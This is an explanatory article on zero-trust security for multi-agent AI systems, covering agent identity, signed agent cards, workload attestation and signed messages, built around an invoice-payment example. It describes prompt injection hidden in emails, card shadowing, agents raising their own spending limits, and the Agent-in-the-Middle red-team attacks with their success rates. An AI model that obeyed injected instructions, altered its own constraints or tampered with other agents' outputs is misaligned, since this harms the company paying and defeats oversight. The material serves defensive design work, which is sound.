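# Zero-trust protocols that keep AI agents from altering their own constraints or each other's outputs

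## Why agents that cooperate still need to verify each other

Zero-trust protocols for AI agents are rules and supporting software for systems in which several agents work on the same job and pass each other tasks, data and permissions. Software outside an agent's language model checks who the agent is, what it may do and what another agent told it, rather than relying on the agent's own claims. It repeats these checks for each new request. Engineers developed this approach in network security for employees, laptops and servers.

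An *agent* is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions and carry them out through tools. An LLM produces text by predicting what comes next. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) gives everyday examples, such as reading an inbox and drafting replies, and notes that realistic deployments often contain several agents. In such a *multi-agent system*, a *coordinator* divides the task among the other agents and passes results between them.

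A company might pay its suppliers through four AI agents. A reader extracts invoices from supplier emails, a coordinator relays them, a checker approves them and a payer calls the bank. The payer may pay at most €5,000, and only to registered suppliers. Both rules are *constraints*, which limit what an agent may do, where it may act or who may reach it. The term also covers the settings of whatever enforces a rule, so the file that stores the €5,000 limit is part of the constraint.

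### What A2A and MCP carry

Two open protocols handle most of the communication in such a system. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) passes work between agents, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to its tools.

Google released A2A in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the freeze of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026 and describes the protocol's four core objects. An *agent card* is a JSON (structured plain-text) document in which an agent states its name, address, skills and login requirements. A *task* is a unit of work with its own identifier and a current state, such as working or completed. *Messages* carry text, files or structured data between the two sides. An *artifact* is what the task produced, such as the invoice record that the reader returns in the example. An agent can also sign its card so that others can detect changes to it (Jones and Blount, 2026, *Where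 A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*).

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This lets companies connect agents they built separately. But a coordinator that receives "approved" from a checking agent can't see how that agent reached its decision.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a different layout. Its *Architecture* (2026) calls the application that contains the model the *host*. The host creates one client for each server it connects to, and the servers offer tools, data and prompt templates. The host keeps the full conversation and enforces security policy and user consent. A server should not see the whole conversation or the other servers. The payer would reach the bank through a server that offers a payment tool.

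The 28 July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) made each request self-contained, with its own protocol version, client identity and client capabilities. The method and tool names are now in the HTTP headers, so a gateway can authorize the call without parsing the body. This suits per-request checking, but the client identity is only a name that the client supplies, so it doesn't prove who sent the request.

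### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is text placed in an agent's input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its principal, the person or organization the agent works for. In direct injection, a user types the text. In indirect injection, an attacker leaves it in material the agent will read later, such as a web page, an email or a database record. *Agentic AI Defense* notes that OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software risks, ranks indirect injection first among the risks to LLM applications. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker only needs to put content where the agent will look, and doesn't need access to the channel between user and agent. For example, if an agent reads the accounts department's email, anyone who knows the address can try to inject instructions by sending a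 message.

The reader's program fetches an email and joins its text to the company's instructions, and the model predicts a continuation from the combined input. An attacker can hide a sentence in the email, in white letters below the invoice, telling the reader to report a higher amount. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) traces the weakness to the application putting developer instructions and third-party data into a single natural-language context, with no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the result as a mismatch of authority, because a source with no right to direct the system influences what it does.

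*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that even a very capable model cannot recognize hostile text by asking whether the text changed its behavior, since legitimate evidence changes behavior too. For example, a supplier's email that corrects an earlier invoice should change what the agent reading it reports.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a stranger's input as a command. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but an LLM has no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC as saying that inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'" (a token is a word or a piece of one). A complete fix may therefore never come. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* lists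 current research approaches, including detecting injections, training models to rank instructions above data, and marking data as data. All of them try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a system with legitimate powers that an outsider can trick it into misusing.

The attack's success rate depends on the model and the test. The survey cites two benchmarks with success rates above 60% across leading models, and a study of commercially used coding agents with rates of 50 to 80%. Some of this evidence comes from older models, so it is a poor guide to current ones. But any rate above zero justifies outside checks, because an attacker can send as many emails as they like.

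Cooperation can spread the problem from one agent to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an attack in which an adversary plants an injection in a database. The agent that queries the database receives the injection in a tool's output and passes it to the coordinator. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same cascade, in which one model's compromised output becomes another's malicious input. These attacks don't require an intruder on the network. The reader in the example can be the right program on the right machine, with valid credentials and an encrypted connection, and still send the coordinator a false invoice.

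### Zero trust and its two control points

Companies used to defend their networks at the edge, with a firewall, and to trust most of what was already inside. An attacker who got past the firewall could then move from machine to machine. *Zero trust* is the response to this: a security approach in which the system verifies and authorizes every request explicitly, and trusts none for its network location or origin. The standard reference comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose Special Publication 800-207 is the work of Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*. It has seven tenets:

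1. All data sources and computing services count as resources.
2. The organization secures all communication, wherever it takes place. A request from inside the company network must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. The organization grants access to each resource per session, with the least privilege the task needs. Access to one resource does not open another.
4. Dynamic policy determines access. The rules take in the identity of the requester and the state of its device or software, and may include behavior and circumstances such as the time.
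5. The organization monitors the integrity and security of all its equipment and software, and trusts none of it inherently.
6. Authentication (who is asking?) and authorization (may they do this?) come before access, and the organization keeps re-evaluating both while the interaction lasts.
7. The organization collects as much information as it can about its assets, network and traffic, and uses it to improve security.

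To apply the tenets, a *policy decision point* decides whether to allow each request, and a *policy enforcement point* passes or blocks it. When the payer asks to call the bank, the enforcement point holds the request and forwards it to the decision point. There, a policy engine compares the request with the rules and logs a verdict, and a policy administrator then instructs the enforcement point to open or close the path. These components communicate over a separate channel from the one that carries application data.

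Rose and colleagues call everything past the enforcement point an implicit trust zone. They compare it to an airport, where everyone who has cleared security is trusted in the boarding area and the checkpoint no longer controls what happens there. Moving the checkpoint close to the resource makes this zone as small as possible. Agent systems tend to enlarge it instead. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a client that authenticates to an agent platform, which separately authenticates to a tool or a second agent. The client therefore trusts that tool or agent without having checked it.

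NIST's text predates today's agents, but most of it applies to them unchanged because its "subjects" include applications and other non-human requesters. The third tenet needs a stricter reading, because an agent may be uncompromised when it logs in and read a hostile email five minutes later. Access should therefore be decided for each request, as in NIST's definition of zero trust, rather than for each session. Liu and colleagues accordingly want every data request, tool call and message between models to be validated before it takes effect. They also ask for formal verification of each input and output, but this is hard to picture for free text such as email, where nobody has the exact statement of correctness that a proof needs.

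### The reference monitor and the untrusted model

An older idea supplies the standard for the enforcing component itself. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, set out the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that stands between programs and the data they want and rules on each access. It has to meet three requirements:

- The system always invokes it. If the payer can reach the bank by a second route, the check on the first is worthless.
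- It is tamper-proof. A program under its control cannot change the monitor or the rules it applies.
- It is small enough to verify, so that people can analyze and test it completely.

The last requirement rules out using a language model as the monitor, because nobody can examine a model's billions of parameters and establish that no email will ever manipulate it. A second model that reviews the first may catch many attacks, but it also reads text, so an attacker can write text that manipulates both. The monitor therefore has to be ordinary code, and it belongs to the *trusted computing base*, the set of components that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

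This leads to the *untrusted-model assumption*, under which the designer assumes that an attacker may control everything an agent's language model writes. That includes the messages it sends, the values it passes to tools, the reasons it gives for its actions, and any claim that someone has already approved a payment. The assumption is a design rule, not a prediction of how often a model will misbehave. Cloud providers already give similar advice. AWS's *Design principles* states that "the agent itself is not a trust boundary" and extends validation to messages between agents.

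The drawback is that rules must be written in a form that code can check. Code can easily check "at most €5,000" but not "pay only invoices that look right", so a company that relies on the second kind of rule still depends on a model's judgment.

### What has to stay intact

The protocols protect two properties. The first, *constraint integrity*, means that no agent can loosen its own constraints or another agent's. In the setting of *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026), an agent loosens its own limits during routine work, without an exotic attack, by using a tool that changes its configuration. The message that led to the change may have come from the owner or an outsider, and the tool cannot distinguish between them. The paper sorts the settings into those that control what the agent may do, those that control where it may act and who may reach it, and those that control how the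 enforcement mechanism behaves. Changing the enforcement settings can do the most damage because it can switch off the check on all the others.

*Output integrity* means that a recipient can detect any change to what another agent produced. It does not prevent changes or guarantee that the original was true.

Four cryptographic tools recur below. A *hash* is a short, fixed-length value computed from data of any length. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. A *message authentication code* (MAC) is a tag computed from a message and a secret key that the sender and recipient share. It reveals changes made by anyone without the key, but either key holder could have created the tag. A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the private key's holder signed exactly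 this data. A *nonce* is a value used only once, so that a recipient can detect when someone resends an old message.

The invoice system can fail in three ways that call for different protection:

- The coordinator changes an invoice of €1,840 to €4,840. The new amount is still under the limit, so the payer's constraints hold while output integrity fails, and the company overpays by €3,000.
- An invoice for €6,200 arrives, and the payer raises its own limit to pay it. Nobody has altered the invoice, but constraint integrity has failed.
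- A genuine email from a registered supplier contains a false bank account, perhaps because a thief has got into the supplier's mailbox. The reader extracts the number correctly, the coordinator relays it unchanged and the payer stays within its limit. Both properties hold, and the payment goes to the thief.

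## How an agent proves its identity

Before the coordinator in the invoice example sends a payment request to the payer, it needs to know whom it is dealing with. That breaks down into three questions:

- Who published the description of the payer that the coordinator read?
- Which program is running at the payer's address right now?
- On whose behalf does that program act?

Who published an agent, which program is running, and whom that program acts for are separate questions, and answering one doesn't answer the others. An honest company may have published the agent card while an intruder has replaced the program behind it, and the right program may be acting for the wrong person. A signature on the agent card identifies the publisher. A *workload identity*, a cryptographic identity for a running program, identifies the program. Whom the program acts for is a matter of delegated authority,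 which has its own section below.

### Card shadowing

A client can find an agent's card at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, in a catalogue of agents or in its own configuration. The client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. *Card Signing*, part of the manual for the agent-building framework AG2, calls the card the client's only source of truth about which address to call and how to log in. Anyone who can alter the card can redirect the calls or remove the login requirement.

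In *card shadowing*, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and, in the version Ghumare describes, changes only the address. A coordinator that searches a catalogue for an agent that pays invoices would then find two cards with the same name and skills, and might send its payment requests to the attacker. Encryption doesn't help, because the attacker's server can hold a valid certificate for its own domain. *Safeguarding AI Agents*, by Fu, Chen and colleagues, shows a copy that also alters the skill descriptions, and warns of agent names with small deliberate misspellings. The paper examines an early version of the A2A software, from before cards could carry signatures.

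### Signing and checking a card

A digital signature covers exact bytes, but JSON allows many byte sequences for the same data. Two programs can write the same card with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and the signature would then fail although nobody had changed the content. Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman's *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, RFC 8785, solves this with a single fixed form. A program removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the fields by name at every level and writes numbers and text in one prescribed way, so that 4.50 becomes 4.5. For example, `{"name": "Payer", "description": ""}` becomes `{"description":"","name":"Payer"}`. Lists keep their order, which matters for A2A because an agent lists its addresses in order of preference.

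Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the publisher signs a card as follows:

1. It removes default values, under rules that the specification fixes, and the `signatures` field, since a signature cannot cover itself.
2. It puts the rest into canonical form.
3. It writes a header that names the signing algorithm (`alg`), the type of object (`typ`) and the key (`kid`). The header may also give a web address for the public key (`jku`).
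4. It encodes the header and the card as plain characters, joins them with a period and signs the result with its private key.
5. It attaches the header and the signature to the card.

The fourth step follows Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, or RFC 7515, which defines the data to sign as:

`base64url(header) + "." + base64url(canonical card)`

The signature also covers the header, so an attacker cannot change the algorithm or the key's name without invalidating the signature. To verify a card, the client finds the public key, rebuilds the canonical form from the card it received, and uses the key to check the signature against that form. The check fails if an attacker has changed even one character of the address.

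### Deciding whose key counts

The header helps the client find a key, but it can't prove whose key it is. Jones describes `kid` as only "a hint". For `jku`, his standard requires the client to validate the server's identity and download the key over an encrypted connection. A thief can meet these requirements by creating a new key pair, signing the shadowed card with it and pointing `jku` to their own server. The client then downloads the thief's key over a secure connection and finds the signature valid.

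The client therefore needs its own list of accepted signers, obtained from somewhere other than the card. Ghumare likewise writes that a signature protects the card's integrity, but the client must decide separately whether to give work to the organization behind the key.

In AG2, the developer supplies a function that receives `kid` and `jku` and returns the verification key. The manual's example ignores both values and always returns one key that the developer preinstalled, which amounts to a list with a single entry. A function that downloaded whatever `jku` pointed to would accept the thief's card. The developer also lists the permitted algorithms. This blocks *algorithm confusion*, in which an attacker chooses an algorithm that makes the verifier misuse its key, for instance by treating a public key as a shared secret.

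Once the developer sets up a signature check, AG2 rejects every unsigned card, since an attacker could otherwise delete the signature. It also checks cards that come from a registry or a file on disk. To change keys without interruption, a publisher can sign with both the old and the new key, because one valid signature is enough.

The A2A specification makes few of these protections compulsory:

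| | Required | Recommended | Optional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of the card | Use canonical JSON and name the algorithm and key, if it signs | | Sign the card; give a `jku` address; attach several signatures |
| Client that reads the card | Never verify with an expired or revoked key | Check at least one signature before trusting a card; fetch keys over a secure channel; check the server's TLS certificate | Keep its own store of trusted keys |
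| Agent that receives requests | Encrypt connections in production; authenticate every request by the methods its card declares | Use TLS 1.3 or later | |

Two agents can therefore comply with the specification even if their cards are unsigned or carry a valid signature from an unknown party. A later section covers how many operators sign their cards in practice.

### Identifying the running program

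A valid card doesn't show that the program now answering at the payer's address is the payer. Programs often prove who they are with a password or an API key in a configuration file, which works just as well for anyone who copies the file. *SPIFFE* is a standard for identifying running programs without such shared secrets, and *SPIRE* is software that issues the identities. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, a SPIFFE identifier might look like this:

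`spiffe://company.example/ns/payments/sa/payer`

It consists of the company's trust domain, a namespace (a subdivision of the Kubernetes cluster) and the service account under which the program runs. SPIRE issues it in four steps:

1. An administrator records which properties a program must have to receive the identifier, such as the namespace `payments` and the service account `payer`.
2. A SPIRE helper process on each machine proves to a central SPIRE server which machine it runs on.
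3. When the payer starts, it asks the helper for an identity and presents no password. The helper gets the caller's process number from the operating system and looks up the properties of that process. This check is called *attestation*.
4. If the properties match the record, the server signs a certificate that links the identifier to a public key. The program receives the certificate and the matching private key.

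The certificate typically lasts hours rather than years, and SPIRE renews it automatically, so a stolen key soon becomes useless. The language model takes no part in these steps, so even if a hidden instruction makes the reader write "I am the payer", the operating system will still identify the process as the reader.

Two programs can then use their certificates for *mutual TLS*. TLS is the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both sides present one, and each signs part of the opening exchange to prove that it holds the matching private key. With this proof, the payer doesn't have to rely on the self-declared client name in an MCP request. It can accept calls from the coordinator and refuse calls from the reader, whatever their network addresses.

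Mutual TLS covers only one connection. If a gateway ends the coordinator's connection and opens a new one to the payer, the payer sees the gateway's certificate, not the coordinator's. A message that must stay verifiable across several hops needs its own signature, as the next section explains.

### Binding the card to the program

Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) combines card signing with SPIRE in Kagenti, a tool, still under development, for managing agents on Kubernetes. Kagenti derives an expected SPIFFE identifier for each card, and only a program whose namespace and service account match that identifier may serve the card.

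At deployment, a helper container obtains a certificate from SPIRE and signs the card with the matching private key. It puts the certificate chain in the signature's header so the verifier doesn't have to fetch a key from a web address. Kagenti then checks the signature, confirms that the chain leads back to the company's SPIRE authority, and compares the identifier in the certificate with the expected one. A thief who copies the payer's card into the cluster fails this comparison because SPIRE won't issue the payer's identifier to a program under a different service account.

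If the check fails in audit mode, Kagenti logs a warning and continues to trust the card. In strict mode, it marks the card as untrusted and can cut off the program's network traffic. Audit mode helps a company introduce the check gradually, but it doesn't stop an attack.

The network control is also coarse, giving verified agents broad access and limiting unverified ones to management traffic with the cluster. A rule such as "only the coordinator may call the payer" would need mutual TLS between the agents, which Red Hat presents as a future step. Its engineers also acknowledge that an attacker who has compromised the company's build system could slip an altered card into a legitimate program, and the check would still pass. They are exploring an additional signature from the build system to prevent this.

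A2A forbids verification with an expired key, so if an agent uses short-lived certificates, a card signed once at startup becomes unusable when the certificate expires, unless something signs it again. Red Hat asks its readers for advice on key rotation, among other things.

### Who holds the signing key

All of these checks depend on who has the private key. If the payer has a tool that can open the key file, a hidden instruction in an email can make the payer send the key to an attacker. The attacker can then sign as the payer from any machine until the certificate expires or the company revokes the key. Under the untrusted-model assumption, the company must therefore keep the key where none of the agent's tools can reach it.

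AG2 advises developers to keep the key, where possible, out of the process that serves the agent. It suggests loading the key from a secret store or signing through a key management service (KMS), which holds the key and returns only signatures. The KMS is the stronger choice because a key loaded from a secret store can still end up in that process's memory.

A separate signer protects the key but doesn't verify the content. If an injected payer submits a false account number, the signer returns a valid signature on it. The separation still limits the damage, because the attacker has to go through the agent for every signature, and the signer can log each request and refuse unexpected types of data. But it can't check whether an ordinary-looking amount is correct.

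SPIRE has a similar weakness. It recognizes a process by its properties, and a command that the agent launches inside its own container may have the same properties as the agent. That command could then obtain the agent's identity. Running such commands in a separate container, under a different service account, prevents this.

### Attestation by hardware

SPIRE relies on the operating system to report what is running, so anyone who controls the machine can falsify the report. On rented hardware, this includes the cloud provider. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system designed to withstand an attacker who controls the host's operating system, storage and network. Omega runs many agents in one *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory an AMD processor protects from the rest of the host. An Nvidia H100 graphics processor (GPU) with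 similar protection runs the language model.

*Hardware attestation* replaces the operating system's report with one that the processor signs. The report contains *measurements*, which are hashes of the components. Omega collects them in layers:

- At startup, the processor measures a small monitor program, and the monitor stores measurements of the firmware and platform software as they load. The GPU supplies a report of its own.
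- When a user first calls an application, Omega measures the agent's code, the language model, any add-on weights and the agent's policy.
- For each request, Omega measures the user's input, the user's policy and the result.

Omega reuses the stored measurements and adds only the new ones, an approach Bodea and colleagues call differential attestation. Each request also carries a nonce from the user. The measurements identify an agent much more precisely than a namespace and a service account do. If someone replaced the payer's language model, the payer's SPIFFE identifier could stay the same, but the measurement would change.

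Bodea and colleagues also verified the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving security properties, assuming an attacker who can read, alter and drop any network message. They proved that after the platform check, the user shares a key with a genuine Omega instance and the attacker doesn't know the key. They also proved that after the user has verified the report on a result, that result came from a genuine instance with the expected configuration, in answer to the user's request, and the attacker has learned neither the request nor the result.

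The proof assumes that AMD's and Nvidia's attestation works and that the connection to the registry of agents and models is secure. It covers only the protocol's design, so an error in Omega's code could still break the protection. Omega also doesn't defend against physical attacks, leaks through side channels such as timing, or the compromise of a component after it is measured.

On web tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Omega's latency was on average 7% higher than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% higher than with containers, a lighter form of isolation. It was 5 to 20% lower per turn than with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. These comparisons exclude measurement time. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds, although caching can avoid much of this on later requests. Attesting a request's input and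 output took about 0.2 seconds.

The prototype also ran without trusted boot and without the hardware privilege levels meant to separate the agents from the platform. Bodea and colleagues estimate that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the latency, but they derived this from the time it takes to switch between levels and didn't measure it in a complete system. The results therefore show that the approach adds little overhead, but the full isolation remains untested.

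Attestation shows which program produced the invoice record, but not whether an instruction hidden in an email affected the record. Such an instruction changes the model's output without changing the model, so the code, model and policy would still match their expected hashes. Omega has a separate policy engine that limits what an agent can do after such an attack.

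## How an agent's output is protected from alteration

Mutual TLS protects the reader's invoice record on its way to the coordinator and again on its way to the payer, but not inside the coordinator. The coordinator decrypts the record on arrival and encrypts it again for the payer. In between, it can change €1,840 to €4,840, and the payer will receive the new amount over a secure connection from a program with a valid certificate.

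The same gap exists wherever an intermediary between agents handles decrypted text. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) points to third-party gateways and message brokers, which legitimately end the TLS connection and can therefore modify the messages they relay. AWS's *Secure multi-agent orchestration* describes the same problem with queues, where transport encryption can't show the receiving agent whether a waiting message has changed. AWS recommends signing the message itself whenever it crosses a trust boundary or passes through an intermediary. Few systems seem to do this. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication.

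### Experiments with altered messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin et al., 2025) measured what an attacker can achieve by controlling only the messages to one agent. In the paper's *Agent-in-the-Middle* attack, the attacker's own language model intercepts every message addressed to that agent and writes new instructions for it. After each exchange, the attacker's model reviews how well the last instructions worked and adjusts them. The attacker knows the task but not how the system is built, and doesn't change the agents themselves.

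The experiment used teams of three to six GPT-4o agents, built with the frameworks AutoGen and Camel and connected in a chain, in a tree, all to all, or at random. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, the attacker tried to shift the answer by four letters, for instance from B to F. On programming tasks, it tried to insert a function that scans the names of the user's files. The attack succeeded in 40.7 to 93.1% of cases on the questions and 73.1 to 98.5% on the programming tasks. When the goal was to make the system refuse to work, the rates were 63.8 to 99.3%.

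He and colleagues suggest that the extra function succeeded more often because the requested program still worked, so the other agents had little reason to object. Agents may also have little reason to object to a changed invoice amount, because the rest of the record may not contradict it.

The results depended heavily on the attacker's position and wording. In the all-to-all AutoGen team, the attack's success rate on the biology questions rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker intercepted messages to the last speaker instead of the second. In the AutoGen tree, more persuasive instructions raised it from 19.5% to 40.7%, so the rates partly reflect how well the attacker argued.

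He and colleagues also attacked two applications in which agents act as the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, the attack succeeded in 75.7 to 100% of cases. In ChatDev, it succeeded in 45.4 to 69.3% of cases through the chief technology officer and the programmer, who help write the code, but never through the chief executive or chief product officer. ChatDev prescribes a goal and an output for each phase, which gives the other agents less opportunity to pass on an unrelated instruction.

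Lun and colleagues rebuilt the attack from its published description and tried it on newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unprotected AutoGen teams failed on every programming task. In Camel teams, success on science questions ranged from 1.4 to 89.8%, depending on how the agents were connected. An earlier study by He and colleagues found chains the most vulnerable, but Lun and colleagues found no consistent link between a team's structure and its resistance. They treat their absolute rates as only indicative, because the rates depend on their reconstruction of the attack.

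When a second language model judged the messages, the attack's success fell to almost zero in the AutoGen and Camel teams, but in Camel the judge also blocked 10.2 to 44.2% of harmless outputs. In MetaGPT it used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system and stopped only some of the attacks. A signature check uses no tokens, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is.

### What A2A and MCP sign

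Neither A2A v1.0 nor the current MCP specification signs individual messages or results.

In A2A, signatures cover agent cards. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists signature verification for cards among the new features. A recipient therefore can't tell from a valid card signature whether someone changed an invoice record that the agent sent later. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives each message an identifier, which the recipient may use to detect duplicates, but an intermediary can copy a message and give the copy a new identifier. Companies could put their own signatures in A2A's metadata fields or define an extension for them, but both sides would first have to agree on the format.

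The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) tightens the login process, for example by tying a client's credentials to the authorization server that issued them. Its list of changes includes no signature for requests or results. The new version lets a server mark some results, such as its list of tools, as public, so that shared intermediaries may store them and serve them to other clients. The protocol gives a client no way to check that such a copy matches what the server sent.

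### Building a signed message

A company that wants output integrity must therefore add it. The message below carries the reader's invoice record to the payer. The coordinator can read and forward the message but cannot change it unnoticed.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | `spiffe://company.example/ns/payments/sa/reader` | Tells the recipient which public key to use |
| Audience | `spiffe://company.example/ns/payments/sa/payer` | Stops anyone from presenting the message to a different agent |
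| Task | `invoice-7731` | Stops reuse in another task |
| Message number | `4` | Exposes repeated and missing messages |
| Expiry | `2026-10-07T14:10:00Z` | Limits how long the message is usable |
| Input hashes | SHA-256 hash of the supplier's email | Records what the reader worked from |
| Body | Supplier, invoice number, account, `"amount": "1840.00"` | Holds the output itself |

The signature covers all seven fields. If it covered only the body, the coordinator could attach a genuine invoice record to another task or extend its expiry.

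Under the untrusted-model assumption, the language model writes only the body. Ordinary code outside the model does the rest:

1. It fills in the sender, audience, task, message number and expiry from its own records.
2. It hashes every input that the program gave the model for this step. If the model chose which inputs to list, a hidden instruction could make it leave out the email that contained the instruction.
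3. It puts the fields into canonical JSON, the same fixed form that A2A uses for signed cards.
4. It has the result signed with the reader's private key, which stays out of the reach of the agent's tools, and attaches the signature.

The payer's software then checks the message before the payer's model or payment tool sees it:

1. It looks up the sender's public key in its own list and rejects unknown senders. It also checks that this sender may supply this type of message, since an invoice record should come only from the reader.
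2. It rebuilds the canonical form from the fields it received and checks the signature.
3. It checks that it is the audience.
4. It checks that the task is open.
5. It checks that the expiry time has not passed.
6. It checks that the message number is higher than the last one it accepted from this sender in this task.
7. It saves the new number and passes the body on.

The software must check the signature before saving the number. Otherwise an attacker could send a forged message numbered 1,000,000, and the payer would reject every genuine message that followed.

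### A changed amount and a replayed approval

Suppose the coordinator changes `1840.00` to `4840.00` and forwards the message. The payer's software rebuilds the canonical form with the new amount, and the signature check in step 2 fails because the reader signed different data. The coordinator can't sign as the reader without the reader's private key. It could name itself as the sender and sign with its own key, but the message would then fail step 1 because the coordinator isn't allowed to supply invoice records. Removing the signature also fails if the payer rejects unsigned messages.

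A *replay* is harder to spot because the attacker resends a valid message unchanged. Suppose the checker sends the payer a signed approval with the number 3 and an expiry of 14:10, and the payer pays the invoice at 14:02. At 14:05 the coordinator sends the same approval again to get a second payment. The signature, sender and audience are correct, the task is still open and the approval has not expired. The payer rejects it because it has already accepted number 3 from the checker. If the coordinator instead presents the approval for another invoice of €1,840, the payer rejects it because the task field does not match.

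The payer must keep its record of accepted numbers in storage that survives a restart. If a restart at 14:04 erases the record, the replay at 14:05 succeeds, and only the expiry time limits the damage. If messages can arrive out of order, the payer needs a list of accepted numbers, not just the highest one.

Message numbers also reveal some deletions, which signatures can't prevent. If the payer receives messages 4 and 6, it knows that message 5 is missing. But if the coordinator withholds the last message of a task, the payer can't detect the deletion from the numbers, because no later message follows.

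### Why a shared key is not enough

A message authentication code such as HMAC would also expose the changed amount, because the coordinator lacks the key to compute a valid tag for €4,840. But the payer could compute one, because it shares that key with the reader. If the company later finds a payment of €4,840 and a matching record with a valid tag, it can't tell whether the reader sent that record or the payer made it up afterwards. A valid signature would show that the record came from the reader, because the payer doesn't have the reader's private key.

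If the whole team shares one HMAC key, the coordinator can forge messages from every agent. A separate key for each pair of agents prevents this, but a team of 20 then needs 190 keys, compared with 20 key pairs for signatures. HMAC is faster than signatures and works well when only the recipient needs to verify who sent a message, for example between two components that the same team controls. It is a poor fit for a chain of agents in which a third party may later need to establish who wrote what.

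### The MCPS proposal

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard way to sign MCP messages. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards but does not endorse a draft by accepting its submission. The latest revision is dated 21 August 2026 and expires on 22 February 2027. Its stated aim is to become a standard, but the IETF's document history for the first version, from March 2026, shows only Sharif's upload and the routine approval of the posting. CyberSecAI, Sharif's company, reports that it also submitted the proposal to MCP's own specification process. The July release of MCP did not include it.

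MCPS adds one field, `mcps`, to an ordinary MCP message. The field contains a version, a timestamp, a random nonce, a signature and the identifier of an *agent passport*. The passport is a signed credential that links an agent's public key to its name and to a web address. The sender hashes the canonical message and signs this object:

`{message_hash, nonce, passport_id, timestamp}`

If an intermediary changes an amount in the message, the hash no longer matches and the signature check fails. To detect replays, the recipient stores each nonce and rejects any message that reuses one. It also rejects messages more than 300 seconds old, with a default tolerance of 60 seconds for inaccurate clocks, so it can safely delete nonces older than that. Like the payer's software above, it stores a nonce only after verifying the signature.

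The signed object has no separate fields for the audience, the task or the inputs. The passport partly limits the audience, because a server must reject a client passport issued for a different web address. The hash would cover a task identifier inside the message, but MCPS doesn't require one. The signature identifies only the program that sent the MCP message. If the coordinator calls the bank's payment tool, MCPS shows the bank that the coordinator sent the amount, but not that the reader extracted it. To show that, the coordinator would have to include the reader's own signed record in the call.

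MCPS also lets a server's author sign its tool definitions. The client stores a hash of each definition and can warn the user or refuse the tool if the hash changes. Sharif stresses that the signature establishes who wrote a definition, not that the tool is safe.

Programs that don't support MCPS ignore the extra field. This allows gradual adoption but also makes a *downgrade attack* possible, in which an intermediary removes all mention of MCPS from the opening exchange so that each side treats the other as not supporting it. MCPS counters this by having both sides sign a hash of the opening exchange and compare the results. A client must also be configured to disconnect when the other side doesn't offer MCPS, because otherwise it may continue without any checks.

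This negotiation depends on the `initialize` handshake, which MCP's July release removed. The August revision of MCPS still uses the handshake to exchange passports, agree on a security level and detect downgrades. The signing method could work with the current version of MCP, but these three functions need a new design.

### Several routes instead of keys

Lun and colleagues agree that signatures would solve the problem of untrusted intermediaries, but they consider it a burden to issue, store and replace private keys across many organizations' agents. They also worry about keeping keys in systems prone to leaking their context. Their alternative, MIRROR, sends the same message over several routes and uses no keys.

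With five routes, three carry the message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The recipient accepts the message if at least three routes deliver the same hash. This protects the message as long as the attacker doesn't control a majority of the routes, because an attacker who changes the message can also compute a new hash to match.

In the tests, the attack never succeeded with one or two compromised routes and always succeeded with three or more. Lun and colleagues point out that this follows from the design, so the result mainly confirms that the software works as intended. All the test routes led to the same backend, so the tests did not show whether routes in a real deployment would be independent. If one provider carries three of the five routes, an attack can succeed by compromising that provider alone. Lun and colleagues therefore recommend that no provider carry a majority,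 for instance by splitting five routes 2, 2 and 1 among three providers. Outages use up the same safety margin as attacks, so one compromised route and two failed ones are enough to block a message.

MIRROR also assumes that the sending and receiving agents are honest. It can protect the reader's message from a gateway on the way to the coordinator, but the coordinator can then change the amount and send the new version over all five routes to the payer. Only a signature that stays with the record from the reader to the payer protects against this. Lun and colleagues did not compare MIRROR with signatures experimentally. Their argument about the burden of managing keys is weak inside one company where SPIRE already issues keys automatically, but it is stronger between companies with no common authority.

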